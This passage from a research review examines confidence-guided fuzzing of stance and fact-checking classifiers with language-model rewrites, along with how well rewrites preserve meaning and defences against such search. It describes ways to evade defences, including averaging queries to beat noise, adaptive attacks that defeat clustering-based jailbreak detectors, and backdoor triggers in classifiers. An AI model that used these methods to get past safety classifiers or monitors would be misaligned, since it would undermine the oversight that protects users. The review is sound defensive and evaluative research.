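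### Is it the feedback or the edit?

Many comparisons between score-based and label-only attacks change both the feedback and the kind of edit. A language model that rewrites whole sentences may beat a synonym attack even with less feedback, but that result doesn't show how much a score helps. The table shows what each comparison changes.

| Comparison | Feedback | Edits | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
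| Moraffah and Liu, within one generator | none, labels or scores | same | perhaps the number of queries |
| Formento and colleagues, against label-only attacks | labels or stated confidence | synonyms | direction of search, number of attempts |
| Guo and colleagues, LBA against TextFooler | labels or scores | single words | direction of search, limits on change |
| Przybyła and colleagues, whole rephrasings against BERT-Attack | scores | whole rephrasings or single words | search method |
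| Bethany and colleagues, with and without revisions | verdicts | whole rewrites | instructions to the rewriter |
| Bethany and colleagues, rewriting against word-level attacks | verdicts or a substitute's scores | whole rewrites or small edits | access to the target |

The kind of edit can matter more than the feedback. In the fact-checking test by Przybyła and colleagues, full rephrasings flipped about twice as many labels as BERT-Attack's word replacements, even though both attacks used confidence scores. The difference was more than 30 points, about twice the largest gain from scores in the first two rows of the table. However, the rephrasings were also freer to depart from the original text.

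Scores matter more than the choice of sentence generator when the generators make similar edits. With labels only, the three generators that Moraffah and Liu tested were within 3 points of each other on long film reviews, while using scores to guide the search added 16 points. A tester with a good rewriter may therefore still gain from scores on long or resistant texts. None of these studies measures that gain for a modern language model. Measuring it would require running the same rewriter with and without scores, with the same number of queries and the same limits on changes in meaning.

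## Do the rewrites keep the original meaning?

Most of ContentFuzz's rewrites probably keep the general meaning of the post, but the evidence is limited, especially for tweets. The evaluation relied on automatic checks, and people reviewed only six examples. In studies of similar methods, human judges have often found that a large share of the apparent errors weren't errors.

### When a flip isn't a fault

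A success rate counts every flip as a classifier mistake, even though the new label may be correct if the rewrite changed the meaning. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from fact-checking. A false claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, while the evidence given to the classifier dated it to 2007. A language model rewrote the claim, changing the year to 2007 and adding a rumour about 2005, and the classifier stopped labelling it as refuted. The usual success rate counts this as a successful attack, although the rewrite had removed the error that made the claim false.

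A rewrite can change a text's meaning without changing its label. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a positive film review, which stays positive whether the writer watched the film at home or at the cinema. A tester who only wants to find classifier errors can accept such a change, but a ContentFuzz user also needs readers to get the writer's message.

### Why the search may favour weaker texts

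Even a careful mutator can produce many invalid flips, because the search selects the texts that change the classifier's answer. Suppose a language model writes 100 rewrites, of which 95 keep the stance and 5 weaken it so much that "neutral" becomes the correct label. The classifier wrongly changes its label on 5 of the 95 and rightly changes it on 4 of the 5. Only 5% of the rewrites lost the stance, but 4 of the 9 flips, or 44%, aren't faults. If a better classifier made only one mistake on the 95, 4 of its 5 flips would be correct answers. ContentFuzz may increase this effect, since it builds on the rewrites that lowered the confidence score.

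Weakening a text is an effective way to change its label. Cen and colleagues had two language models rewrite 400 false claims in five styles, one of which removed or blurred important details. When Mistral-7B wrote in this style, 78.40% of the rewrites flipped the label of a classifier built on Gemma. Only 0.27%, or one in 375, flipped the label and still made the original claim. The models got no feedback from the classifier and were told to weaken the text. A search guided by confidence scores could end up weakening the text without any such instruction.

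Cen and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 restore the original claim in 40 invalid rewrites that had flipped a label, using as few edits as possible. All 40 repaired rewrites passed the automatic meaning check, but only 9 still misled the classifier. Most of these flips therefore depended on the change in meaning, or at least on wording that the repair removed.

The fact-checking attack by Bethany and colleagues shows a milder version of the problem. Its successful rewrites used more words like "might", "reportedly" and "potentially" than the originals. Bethany and colleagues consider these changes stylistic, and the rewrites had passed several automatic meaning checks. But "crime reportedly rose" is a weaker claim than "crime rose", so a careful fact-checker might judge the two differently.

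### What the automatic checks can miss

**BERTScore** compares texts token by token. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. BERTScore then matches each token with the most similar token in the other text and averages the similarities:

- *R* = the average best match for the tokens of the original
- *P* = the average best match for the tokens of the rewrite
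- F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Words with opposite meanings can have similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts. Huang and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.846 between BERT's embeddings of "accept" and "reject". If one replaces the other in a 20-token text and the other 19 tokens match perfectly, the score is still about 0.99. Similarly, if a review already contains the word "not", a second "not" that reverses its verdict can match the existing one and barely lower the score.

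Huang and colleagues tested how well BERTScore matched human judgements of whether word-level edits had kept the meaning. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faithful edit scores higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50. BERTScore reached only 0.53 to 0.61 on five datasets, while their own method, AEON, which focuses on the words around each edit, reached 0.63 to 0.84.

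**Entailment models** classify whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Testers run them in both directions because the forward test, from original to rewrite, can miss a weakened claim that the backward test would catch. For example, "the council must close Main Street to cars" roughly implies "the council should consider closing Main Street to cars", but the reverse doesn't hold. Neither test measures stance directly, so a rewrite could pass both and still lose a word that signalled approval. The models also make mistakes.

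**Perplexity** is the measure of predictability that rewrite and rollback uses to judge fluency. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁))

Low perplexity suggests fluent writing, but "The plan will work" and "The plan will fail" are both fluent and have opposite meanings. A tester can use perplexity to help remove garbled text, but not to judge whether a fluent rewrite keeps the original meaning.

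Cen and colleagues tested how well such filters remove invalid flips. Unlike BERTScore, their similarity filter compared one embedding per text. Their perplexity filter rejected texts with a perplexity above 100. The table shows the share of claims whose labels flipped, among those the classifier originally got right.

| Rewrites | Classifier | All flips | After similarity filter | After perplexity filter | Claim preserved |
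|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, details removed | Gemma | 41.07% | 40.27% | 20.53% | 2.13% |
| Mistral, details removed | Gemma | 78.40% | 32.00% | 48.00% | 0.27% |
| GPT-4.1, complex rewriting | BERT | 57.10% | 55.29% | 56.19% | 51.66% |
| Mistral, complex rewriting | BERT | 90.03% | 60.73% | 89.43% | 15.11% |

Mistral appears to be the stronger attacker against BERT when invalid flips are counted, but GPT-4.1 leads by a wide margin once they are removed. The last column also comes from an automatic check, which splits each claim into separate facts and uses an entailment model to test whether the rewrite still supports them all. Two experts labelled a sample of 400 rewrites, and the check's results matched their final labels on 87.5%. About a fifth of the rewrites that passed the check were invalid, so even the lower figures in the last column may be somewhat too high.

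### ContentFuzz's results

He and colleagues used all three measures on the rewrites that had flipped a label. The BERTScore ranges below cover the four classifiers.

| Posts | BERTScore | Forward entailment | Backward entailment | Backward neutral | Backward contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.88–0.89 | 80.62% | 66.67% | 29.06% | 4.27% |
| News comments | 0.87–0.90 | 97.56% | 92.04% | 7.42% | 0.54% |
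| Weibo | 0.75–0.77 | 94.03% | 92.44% | 6.58% | 0.99% |
| All | not given | 93.88% | 90.46% | 8.41% | 1.12% |

He et al. write that entailment exceeds 90% in both directions and that contradictions are at most 1.12% "across all datasets". Those figures are for the pooled data, and neither holds for tweets alone. The percentages imply that the pool was only about 7% tweets, with 24% news comments and 69% Weibo posts. If each dataset counted equally, entailment would average 90.7% forwards and 83.7% backwards.

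For a third of the tweets, the original didn't follow from the rewrite. If all of those rewrites had lost the stance, RoBERTa's success rate on tweets would drop from 67% to roughly 45%. The true drop is probably smaller, because a rewrite can omit a detail without changing the stance, and entailment models may handle short, informal posts badly. But the low contradiction rate is only weak evidence that the rewrites kept the stance, because a rewrite that weakens a stance until it disappears would usually be labeled neutral rather than contradictory.

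BERTScore gives a different ranking, with Weibo lowest. He and colleagues take this to mean that the Chinese rewrites kept slightly less of the meaning. However, BERTScore normally uses different embedding models for English and Chinese, so the scores may not be comparable.

BERTScore also favours attacks that leave most words unchanged. On tweets with BERT as the target, BERT-Attack scored 0.934 and ContentFuzz 0.889, although BERT-Attack's replacements often made little sense. BERT-Attack's altered tweets had on average 4.1 times the perplexity of the originals, compared with 0.42 times for ContentFuzz's. Across all classifiers and datasets, ContentFuzz's ratio ranged from 0.16 to 0.75. This is good evidence of fluency, but text written by a language model tends to be predictable to other language models whether or not it keeps the original meaning.

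He and colleagues also tested whether BERTScore similarity falls as the search continues, using tweets that flipped RoBERTa's label. The fitted line fell by 0.0000666 per round, or less than 0.01 over 100 rounds, and chance could easily explain a slope that small (p = 0.213). Judging from the published statistics, the line was fitted to about 70 points, each an average for one round number, and the averages for late rounds may come from very few posts. A large fall in BERTScore is unlikely, but the score would hardly change if a rewrite weakened "must" to "should".

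### The examples that people reviewed

One published example is a tweet whose writer opposed legal abortion. The rewrite mentions difficult times and "a disturbing increase in the loss of young lives", but not abortion. BERT changed its label from "against" to "neutral", with a confidence score of 0.67. According to He and colleagues, the rewrite expresses the same position more calmly.

Someone who knows the topic may well read it that way, and BERT received the topic along with the post. But a person who sees the post on social media might think of a war, an epidemic or road accidents. That reader may see no stance on abortion, so the rewrite fails to convey the writer's message even if BERT's new label is wrong.

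A Chinese example raises a similar doubt. In translation, the original post sympathetically describes "true conservatives" who oppose abortion and "gender confusion". The rewrite changes these terms to "traditional conservatives" and "gender diversity", and RoBERTa changed its label from "favor" to "neutral", with a score of 0.98. The factual content is much the same, but the loaded words expressed part of the writer's approval, so "neutral" may be the better label for the rewrite.

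He and colleagues reviewed the six published examples, along with two independent researchers from other fields, and all agreed that the rewrites kept the core meaning. He and colleagues don't describe any attempt to hide which texts were rewrites, and published examples are rarely a random sample. Even in a random sample, six successes out of six would be consistent with up to 39% of all rewrites changing the core meaning, at the 95% confidence level. He and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic measures don't directly show whether people see the stance as unchanged.

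### What human judges found elsewhere

Early human studies tested attacks that replace single words. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, people rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and those of a genetic attack 2.70, both well below 4 ("agree"). In one film review, TextFooler changed "riveting" to "baffling" and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". BERT then labeled the review "negative", which seems correct for the altered text.

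The researchers then made TextFooler's similarity limits much stricter and added a grammar check. The average rating for short film reviews rose from 3.37 to 4.18, but the success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Part of that fall may have come from the stricter limits excluding valid rewrites.

Huang and colleagues sampled 500 apparent errors from four word-level methods and had three crowd workers judge each one. In 44% of cases, the workers' majority label differed from the label the test expected, so the error was a false alarm. The meaning had changed in 71% of cases, and 57% of the texts sounded unnatural. Filtering the tests with AEON reduced false alarms to 26%.

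An attack can score well on automatic measures of meaning and still get very poor ratings from people. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes a word-level attack that uses confidence scores and flips more than 99% of labels in many tests. Human judges in a 2024 competition found that only 7% of a sample of its rewrites kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. An automatic measure of meaning gave the attack 0.84 out of 1 on the same fact-checking dataset, with the RoBERTa classifier that most of the sample had targeted. The judges saw only fact-checking texts, where changing one name or number can change the claim, so the ratings may be worse than they would be for sentiment or stance.

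Language models write more natural rewrites, but these can still change the meaning. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) applied 36 metamorphic relations to three language models. The rewrites came from simple rules or from one of the three models. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same research group, reports that only about 62% of 937 apparent failures were genuine. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports that the share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and task. These tests didn't select rewrites by confidence, so a search that does, like ContentFuzz's, could produce a higher share of false alarms.

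*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) had a language model rewrite claims with 23 persuasion techniques, under instructions to keep the facts identical. A trained annotator compared each of 690 rewrites with the evidence. The original label was still correct for 97% of the rewrites that used repetition but only 7% of those that appealed to fear, and the average across techniques was about 73%. Most of the rewrites that no longer matched their label had become too vague or subjective to verify, and few had reversed the claim. The researchers dropped the eight worst techniques before running their attacks, which raised the average to 90%.

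The experts in Cen and colleagues' study were stricter or had worse texts to judge. The published accuracy figures imply that they accepted 180 of the 400 rewrites, or 45%. Some of the rewriting styles were designed to remove or mix up facts, so the 45% isn't an estimate for ordinary paraphrasing.

Some attacks barely affect how accurately people label a text. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), four people judged whether texts were sensitive or toxic, using 50 originals and their altered versions from each of two datasets. Their accuracy fell from 0.84 on the originals to 0.82 on the altered versions in one dataset, and from 0.97 to 0.94 in the other. This may be partly because the attack never queries its target, so it can't keep rewriting a text until the target's confidence drops.

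### What an adequate human test would look like

A better test of ContentFuzz would take a random sample of flips from each dataset and mix the rewrites with original posts. Several annotators would label each text without knowing whether it was original or rewritten, and no annotator would see both versions of a post. They would need a "can't tell" option, because the persuasion study suggests that rewrites that fail to keep the original meaning more often make it vague than reverse it.

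The original posts show how often people disagree with the dataset's labels even without any rewriting. If annotators give the expected label to 90% of the originals and 75% of the rewrites, rewriting has probably cost about 15 percentage points. With 200 rewrites from each dataset, the margin of error for each dataset would be at most about 7 points. The tester could then report a valid success rate, as Cen and colleagues do:

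valid success rate = (number of flips that keep the correct label) / (number of originally correctly classified texts)

Having annotators also judge rewrites that didn't flip the label would show whether the search tends to select texts that have lost their meaning. Showing the topic to only half of the annotators would reveal how many rewrites depend on it, as the abortion example seems to.

Several studies already use parts of this design. Guo and colleagues had ten volunteers label the sentiment of 50 altered texts for each attack and dataset. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), two annotators answered questions using only the altered text, and a third judged the cases where they disagreed. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 participants were given a summary of the events and rated how realistic the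 original and altered statements were. The average ratings were almost identical, between 3.83 and 3.89, but a statement can fit a summary and still omit something important.

Labels alone can't show whether a rewritten post kept the writer's reasons, so a separate group should compare the originals with the rewrites. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* recommends asking people whether the changes preserve the meaning. People asked only whether two texts are similar may say yes because most of the words match.

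The test should also report how far the annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 80% of texts and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.60. Bethany and colleagues got a similar value, 0.61, when three annotators judged whether 200 pairs of claims had the same meaning. They used those judgements to set their automatic thresholds, but no one rated the final rewrites. At that level of agreement, one person's judgement of a rewrite isn't very reliable, and a majority vote among three or more people would be safer.

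## What makes a classifier harder to fuzz?

A confidence-guided fuzzer needs a score that changes as it gets closer to flipping the label, enough queries to use that score, and at least one acceptable rewrite that flips the label. A defence can target any of these. Restricting scores or queries makes such rewrites harder to find, but only changing the classifier or its input can remove the classifier's faults.

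### Hiding or blurring the score

The simplest defence is to return the label without the confidence score. Attackers can still use label-only methods or ask a language model to state its confidence, and both approaches find many inputs that flip the label. Removing the score also hurts honest users who rely on it to send doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

Rounding confidence scores hides many small changes from a fuzzer but still reveals large ones. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, write that a defender can easily stop score-based attacks by truncating the probabilities or adding noise to them, though their own experiments, on images, test a different defence. If a service rounds its scores to one decimal place, a rewrite that lowers confidence from 0.83 to 0.76 gets the same 0.8 as its seed, and ContentFuzz would discard it. A rewrite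 that reaches 0.58 would still count as progress. Rounding therefore probably does more to stop word substitutions, which tend to move the score in small steps, than to stop whole-text rewriting.

Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, add random noise to the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. The same text then gets a slightly different score each time. An attacker who tries to measure the importance I(*w*) of a word gets

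I′(*w*) = I(*w*) + *e*

where *e* is a random error that averages zero. In one news item, "Airlines" mattered most to the classifier, but the noise made "Yesterday" look more important.

On news topics, the noise raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attack from 36.8% to 50.1% and the average number of queries from 317 to 701. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only about half a percentage point, to 93.7%.

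The errors average zero, so an attacker can reduce them by repeating each query and taking the mean. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this. Averaging takes extra queries, so the defence should work best alongside a query limit.

Noise also flips some labels by chance. Against a label-only attack, it raised BERT's accuracy from 58.3% to between 78.8% and 85.7%, depending on the amount of noise. Hoang and colleagues measured this by running the classifier five times on each text the attack found and taking the most common label. The attack accepted a flip after it occurred once, so a version that rechecked its flips might have done better.

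### Scores that stop moving

A classifier can look robust merely because its scores hardly change. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed this with a DeBERTa classifier of short film reviews. They divided its logits by a temperature *T* before applying softmax:

P(*k* | *x*; *T*) = exp(*z*ₖ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

A temperature far below 1 makes the classifier extremely confident without changing any of its labels. Suppose an edit narrows the difference between a text's two logits from 2.0 to 1.8, which lowers the score from 0.88 to 0.86. At a temperature of 0.1, the differences become 20 and 18, and both scores round to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, so the attack can no longer detect the edit's progress.

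The table gives the classifier's accuracy under four attacks. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS change words, and DeepWordBug changes characters.

| Attack | Original scores | Overconfident scores | After the tester rescales them |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 54.4% | 17.8% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 65.6% | 21.6% |

The overconfident version looks about three times as robust against three of the attacks, even though any text that misleads one version also misleads the other. To expose the illusion, the tester looks for the temperature that best fits a set of labelled texts:

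*T** = the value of *T* that minimises Σ −log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ; *T*)

Here *y*ᵢ is the correct label of text *x*ᵢ. The tester runs the attack on the rescaled scores and then tries the resulting texts on the unmodified classifier. Nearly all of the apparent robustness disappears, as the last column shows.

Developers can accidentally make a classifier seem harder to fuzz than it is. One training method meant to make classifiers robust scales every weight update to the same size, and Raina and colleagues found that this step made the classifier almost 100% confident. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack was 56.5%, but fell to 18.4% when its confidence scores were rescaled. A fuzzer such as ContentFuzz could fail for the same reason, because its pool of inputs empties after one round if every score rounds to 1. A low success rate against a very confident classifier is therefore weak evidence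 of robustness until the test is repeated with rescaled scores.

Rescaling requires the logits or very precise probabilities. If a service returns only rounded scores, outsiders can't recover the differences that rounding removed, so overconfidence may actually slow their search. They can still search on a similar model and try the resulting texts on the service. Texts that Raina and colleagues found with the ordinary classifier also lowered the accuracy of an overconfident one, though by less than a search with rescaled scores did. All of these tests used encoder models like BERT, so they don't show how strong the effect is for language models that generate their labels as text.

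### Limiting the number of queries

Query limits work well against attacks that replace single words. The standard word-by-word attack that Belde and colleagues tested against DistilBERT needed an average of 153 queries per news item. A limit of 100 queries would stop it on a long film review before it had ranked all the words.

Whole-text rewriting needs far fewer queries. The fact-checking attack by Bethany and colleagues was limited to ten queries per claim, and half of ContentFuzz's successful runs on tweets needed ten or fewer. Cost is also a weak deterrent. The fact-checking attack, which used GPT-4o for the rewriting, cost $0.30 to $0.50 and took 45 to 90 seconds per claim.

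A service could allow fewer than ten queries per text, but each rewrite is a new text, so the service has to recognise which queries belong to the same search to enforce the limit.

### Recognising a search in progress

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed a way to detect attacks on image classifiers. Its detector remembers past queries and looks for sequences in which each image closely resembles earlier ones. The paper also presents a general strategy for evading such detectors.

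Similar queries can be innocent, like successive frames from a security camera, so Lee and colleagues also check how the scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores are correlated, whereas the researchers expect the scores of the camera frames to be independent. Their method detected up to 100% of attacks on image classifiers, with a false positive rate of at most 6%. That rate could still be too high in practice. If it applied to whole sequences and one sequence in 1,000 were an attack, the service would get about 60 false alarms for every attack it caught.

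A confidence-guided text fuzzer should leave a similar trace, because each rewrite it builds on scores lower than the last. But a run that succeeds within ten queries leaves little of this trace.

How a detector measures similarity probably determines whether rewriting a whole text evades it more easily than editing words. A detector that compares words should easily match two versions of a review that differ in one word, but it may miss a full paraphrase. Comparing meanings should catch both, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

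Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, on classifiers that block harmful requests to language models. Their defence groups queries from all users by meaning, and a language model judges any group that reaches five queries. This reduced attackers' success rate from 77% to 0% when they searched using small edits, and from 80% to 9% when they searched using a language model's rewrites. However, attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded in up to 100% of cases.

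The two searches also differed in their methods and had very different query budgets, so the gap between 0% and 9% doesn't show that rewriting is harder to detect. The defence also relies on groups of harmful requests looking suspicious. Five similar posts about a new tax are normal, so a stance classifier would need some other way to distinguish a fuzzer's queries from ordinary debate. No study appears to have compared word edits with whole-text rewrites under the same detector on an ordinary text classifier.

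Other detectors examine each text separately. *RTD-Guard* (2026) looks for altered texts without needing examples of attacks, but it assumes the attacker substitutes words, as TextFooler does. A fluent paraphrase may contain no out-of-place word for such a detector to find.

A service that detects an attack can reject the query, slow the user down, distort the output, ban the account, or repeat its stored answer to the earlier, similar query (*AdvQDet*, 2024). A stored answer gives the attacker no new information and rarely bothers honest users. With text, however, it could be wrong, since two reviews that differ only by the word "not" look very similar but need different labels.

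### Retraining on the texts that fuzzing finds

Developers can add the texts that flipped a label to the training data, correctly labeled, and retrain the classifier. In tests by Raina and colleagues, this helped mostly against the kind of edit used in the added texts. Retraining on texts from DeepWordBug raised accuracy under that attack from 20.1% to 37.4%, but accuracy under TextFooler rose only from 17.8% to 22.4%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 89.0% to 87.1%.

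Retraining on a language model's rewrites has had mixed results. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) tested detectors of text written partly by AI. Detectors trained only on ordinary texts did much worse on paraphrases. Training on texts paraphrased once kept performance steady, even on texts paraphrased twice. Adding twice-paraphrased texts to the training data brought very little further improvement.

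*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found weak and inconsistent gains from training on paraphrases. Such training sometimes made models that rank search results less robust to simple edits. The two results are compatible because, after training, the detectors were tested on more paraphrases, while the ranking models were tested on other kinds of changes.

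Rewrites that lost the original meaning are a particular danger in retraining. If a rewrite weakens support for a road closure until "neutral" is correct, but the training data still labels it "favor", the classifier learns a mistake. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) kept only paraphrases with a similarity of at least 0.85 to the original. In preliminary tests, lower thresholds let in rewrites with a different meaning, and higher ones removed useful variety. Automatic similarity measures miss many changes in meaning, so some human checking would still be sensible.

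A fixed set of rewrites may also stop being difficult once the classifier has learned it. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) requests 21 rewrites of each malicious instruction, three in each of seven styles, and generates them all before training. A fuzzer can search the retrained classifier for new faults. The most informative experiment would be to retrain a stance classifier on ContentFuzz's valid flips and then run ContentFuzz on it again, but no one appears to have done this.

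Raina and colleagues also tried a method that needs no altered texts. They divided the logits by 200 during training, which pushes the network to produce logits that are further apart. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%. They measured both figures after rescaling the scores, so the gain doesn't come from the illusion described above. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by about one point. The gain is modest, as the attack still succeeded on most reviews.

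### Voting over altered copies

Randomised smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each one, and returns the most common label. SAFER makes these copies by replacing words with random synonyms, and RanMASK by hiding random words. The method can provide a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change of a certain size will flip the label.

Suppose a classifier hides 45 of a text's 50 words in each copy, leaving 5 visible. If an attacker replaces two words, only copies that show at least one of them can change their vote. The share of such copies is

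1 − C(48, 5) / C(50, 5) ≈ 0.19

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* words out of *n*. If a label has more than 69% of the votes over all possible copies, it will keep a majority whichever two words the attacker changes. In practice, the classifier estimates the share from a sample, so it needs a slightly larger lead.

A certificate of this kind provides almost no guarantee against whole-text rewriting. If a rewrite replaces 40 of the 50 words, more than 99.9% of the copies contain at least one new word, so no lead is large enough to guarantee the label.

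Hoang and colleagues compared both methods with their own noise on long film reviews, with BERT as the classifier. TextFooler could change at most 10% of the words.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under TextFooler | Time for the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 11.9% | 75 seconds |
| Noise inside the network | 91.9% | 49.1% | 77 seconds |
| RanMASK | 92.6% | 35.8% | 1,752 seconds |
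| SAFER | 92.1% | 50.5% | 1,772 seconds |

SAFER did slightly better than noise but took 23 times as long. On news topics, RanMASK was the strongest of the three, at 54.6%, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by about four points. The comparison may overstate how well the noise method works, because the attack didn't average repeated queries.

### Rewriting the input first

A service can also rewrite each text before classifying it, to try to remove whatever might mislead the classifier. Bethany and colleagues based such a defence on patterns in their successful attacks, which had made claims more hedged, 28% to 54% longer and much harder to read. The defence uses GPT-4o to put each claim into simple, direct language and remove ambiguous qualifiers.

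| Fact-checking system | Attack success | With simplification | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 30.35% | 10.57% | 65.18% |
| Verifact | 40.34% | 20.77% | 48.50% |
| Perplexity | 19.95% | 10.43% | 47.73% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.02% | 58.28% | 39.93% |

Bethany and colleagues don't report how simplification affects accuracy on ordinary claims. Accuracy could fall significantly, because removing "reportedly" from "crime reportedly rose" produces a stronger claim, which may need a different verdict. They also don't report an attack that uses the defended system's verdicts on simplified claims to search for rewrites that still work after simplification.

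The rewriting model can also fail. When Sultana and colleagues tested paraphrasing as a defence, GPT-4o at first repeatedly returned a statement about its training data instead of a paraphrase, so they had to write a new prompt.

For some tasks, a service can use evidence that rewriting the text doesn't affect. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) changed surface features of bots' tweets, such as links, hashtags and capital letters, to match those of human tweets. The AUC of a classifier that used the content fell from 0.842 to 0.785, while the AUC of one that used the accounts' behaviour stayed at 0.981. Such evidence helps when the label describes the author, but not when it describes the text itself, as stance and sentiment labels do.

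### Fuzzing as a defence

*ParaFuzz* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used fuzzing to protect classifiers from backdoors. Someone who tampers with a classifier's training can teach it to give a chosen label to any text that contains a secret trigger, such as an odd word like "cf", a Bible-like style or a certain sentence structure. ParaFuzz has ChatGPT paraphrase each incoming text. If the label changes, it treats the change as a sign that the paraphrase removed a trigger; otherwise, it treats the text as clean.

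ChatGPT often left the trigger in place when it received a simple instruction, so ParaFuzz searches for a better one. Its seeds are paraphrasing prompts rather than texts:

1. It picks the prompt with the best detection score so far.
2. ChatGPT creates variants of it by keeping its key words, copying its structure, or making random changes and combining it with other prompts.
3. ParaFuzz tests each variant on clean texts and on texts with an artificial trigger, which a separate tool has estimated from the classifier.
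4. It keeps a variant that beats the best score or exposes a text that no earlier prompt exposed.

ParaFuzz keeps a prompt if it improves the detection score, which is the F1 score for finding texts that contain a trigger, or if it adds to what Yan and colleagues call sentence coverage by exposing a text that earlier prompts missed. For example, if one prompt exposes the first and second of three texts and another exposes the second and third, each finds two thirds of them, but together they find all three. ContentFuzz keeps only changes that improve its score.

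ParaFuzz averaged an F1 of 90.1% across 27 classifiers, compared with 80.3% for the best of three older methods. Of these classifiers, 24 had the simplest kind of trigger, which consists of fixed characters, words or phrases. When the trigger was a sentence structure, ParaFuzz's F1 fell to 77.6% because it missed a third of the triggered texts, though none of the older methods exceeded 11.2%.

ParaFuzz relies on clean texts keeping their labels when paraphrased. They did so often enough to keep false alarms low when Yan and colleagues tested the method on sentiment and news topics. But a stance classifier as fragile as those that He and colleagues fuzzed might also change its label for many paraphrased clean posts, and ParaFuzz would wrongly flag these ordinary errors as signs of a backdoor.
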